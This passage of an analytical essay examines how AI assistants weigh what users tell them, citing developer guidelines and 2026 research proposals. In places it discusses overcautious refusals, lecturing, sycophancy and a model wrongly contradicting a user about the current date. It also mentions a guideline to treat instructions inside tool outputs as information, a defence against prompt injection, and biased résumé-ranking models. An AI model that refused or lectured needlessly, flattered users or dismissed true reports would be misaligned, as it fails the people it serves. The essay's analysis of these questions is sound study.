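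The speaker's identity plays no part in this exchange, though a relevant fact about her could. If she said she was a pharmacist and had seen the notice on the pharmacy trade's alert system, the assistant would have reason to think a mix-up less likely. It could not verify that claim either, so it should still ask for the number.

### What developers have written down

In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic recognises that Claude usually cannot verify who is writing to it. It says Claude should by default treat a user as a relatively, but not unconditionally, trusted adult member of the public. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the reply that would be best across all of them.

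This exercise works well for the recall. Nearly everyone who sent that message would be right or honestly mistaken, and almost nobody would gain by lying, so the best policy is to ask for the number and fetch a pharmacist. The exercise would give a different result for the man who wants a list of his wife's medicines. But it is a rule for how to act when a claim might be false, and it is little help in judging how probable the claim is. Pozzi might also object that it judges people by who else would send the same message. Asking for details partly answers that objection, because each answer narrows the group of people who could be writing.

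The constitution also lists lecturing people who have not asked for it and assuming bad intent on thin evidence as failures of excessive caution. But the rule against assuming bad intent does not cover the bad assistant in the recall example, which thought the customer was sincere but had been fooled.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, warns against condescension and says models should state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Under its rule against sycophancy, which comes closest to the problem of credence, a model should not change its position merely to agree with a user, and the facts in its answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. On a careful reading, the rule allows a user's report to change the answer, since a customer who mentions a letter has supplied evidence, not just rephrased her question. A model trained to resist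 disagreement might not learn that distinction. The small models that Ma and colleagues trained to keep their answers did not learn it.

The Model Spec also says that a model should treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information, not as orders. A model can follow this rule, which protects against prompt injection, without doubting what a document reports. If the guess about Gemini's training is right, Gemini had learned to doubt what such material reports as well as to disregard the instructions in it.

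Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that if a prompt contains a scenario that contradicts real-world facts, such as one in which crabs are fictional, the model may fall back on its training data. It advises developers to state explicitly that the text they provide is the only source of truth for the session. This advice is for imaginary scenarios. Applying it to a customer's messages would go too far, because the assistant would then have to believe whatever she wrote.

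A written rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI's rules already warned against condescension when users complained that one version of ChatGPT was preachy.

### Proposals from 2026

Karnatak and colleagues propose three conditions that a system must meet before people are justified in relying on it. The first, epistemic humility, means showing the limits of what it knows in a way that people can act on, and continuing to do so when they question it. The second, epistemic access, means that people can inspect the basis of an answer and contest it. The third, resistance to epistemic injustice, includes giving equal weight to what people say regardless of any signs of their identity. Doing very well on one condition does not make up for failing another, so a single overall score could hide a serious fault.

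The rule that a system should give everyone's word equal weight is better read as requiring it to ignore cues that have no bearing on reliability. Taken literally, the rule would allow a system to disbelieve everyone equally, or to waste good evidence by ignoring a pharmacist's training on a question about drugs. Karnatak and colleagues allow differences based on professional status if they are explicit and justified by what the person is likely to know. Auditors would need evidence about which cues are unrelated to reliability.

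Part of the third condition is already testable. Karnatak and colleagues cite an audit in which Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that match résumés to job descriptions, changing only the names on the résumés. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of comparisons by race. Karnatak and colleagues compare this to what Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice, in which prejudice keeps anyone from asking for a person's contribution. They acknowledge that ranking résumés is not an exchange of testimony and that the models hold no prejudice. Wilson and Caliskan also did not observe any recruiters, so they could not measure how many qualified people recruiters overlooked because of the rankings.

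There is a little evidence about how people respond when a system explains its limits. Karnatak and colleagues draw on experience with AVA, which answers questions about development policy from a library of reports and has had more than 2,200 professional users. When the library held about 50 reports, AVA declined to answer 40% to 70% of questions, and users concluded that it was not very capable. After the library grew to more than 4,000 reports, AVA declined fewer than 10%, and its stated reasons for declining became a useful sign of how strong the evidence was. This suggests that explaining doubt works best when doubt is fairly rare. But AVA had also become much more useful, which could account for users' better opinion of it, and it was explaining doubts about its own library, not about what users had told it.

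Karnatak and colleagues also recommend calibrated friction, in which an interface slows people down in proportion to the risk of relying on an answer, for instance by prompting them to open a source. They cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think before they accepted a machine's advice reduced excessive reliance on it. Friction could apply to the machine too. The pharmacy chain could require its assistant to ask a customer one question before contradicting her about something only she had seen. Karnatak and colleagues describe their framework as a statement of principle, not a validated measure, and say that resistance to epistemic injustice is the condition researchers are furthest from being able to assess at scale.

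In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents should become truth-seeking, meaning that they should question their own assumptions, look for evidence against them, and revise even core beliefs when they find it. They say that current agents do not do this on their own and generally cannot correct their errors without outside feedback. The research they cite for the second claim dates from 2023, and Lee's experiment shows that even a small model can now correct many wrong answers if it has room to reason. To the extent that the claim still holds, it is a good reply to the argument from superiority, because a system that cannot find its own mistakes needs users who can point them out.

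Marchal and colleagues suggest assessing, among other things, whether a model identifies and respectfully challenges false assumptions in what a user writes. They accept that users may find such challenges unhelpful or pedantic. A greater difficulty is that the test covers the user's false assumptions but not the model's. Gemini 3 challenged a correct assumption as if it were false when it told Karpathy that the year was 2024. An assessor who did not know the date might have marked it down for rudeness but not for being wrong.

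A fairer test would also count how often a model gives up a false assumption when a user corrects it. Events after the training data ends suit this well, because the researcher knows what happened and the model does not. Researchers could collect real events and invent equally plausible ones, have users report both, and record the probability the model gives each event before and after the report. If the users were real people who believed what they reported, the researchers could also measure how often their reports were right, and so estimate how much credence the reports were due. Varying the names attached to the same reports would show whether the model withheld more of that credence from some people than from others. Neither proposal includes results from such a test.
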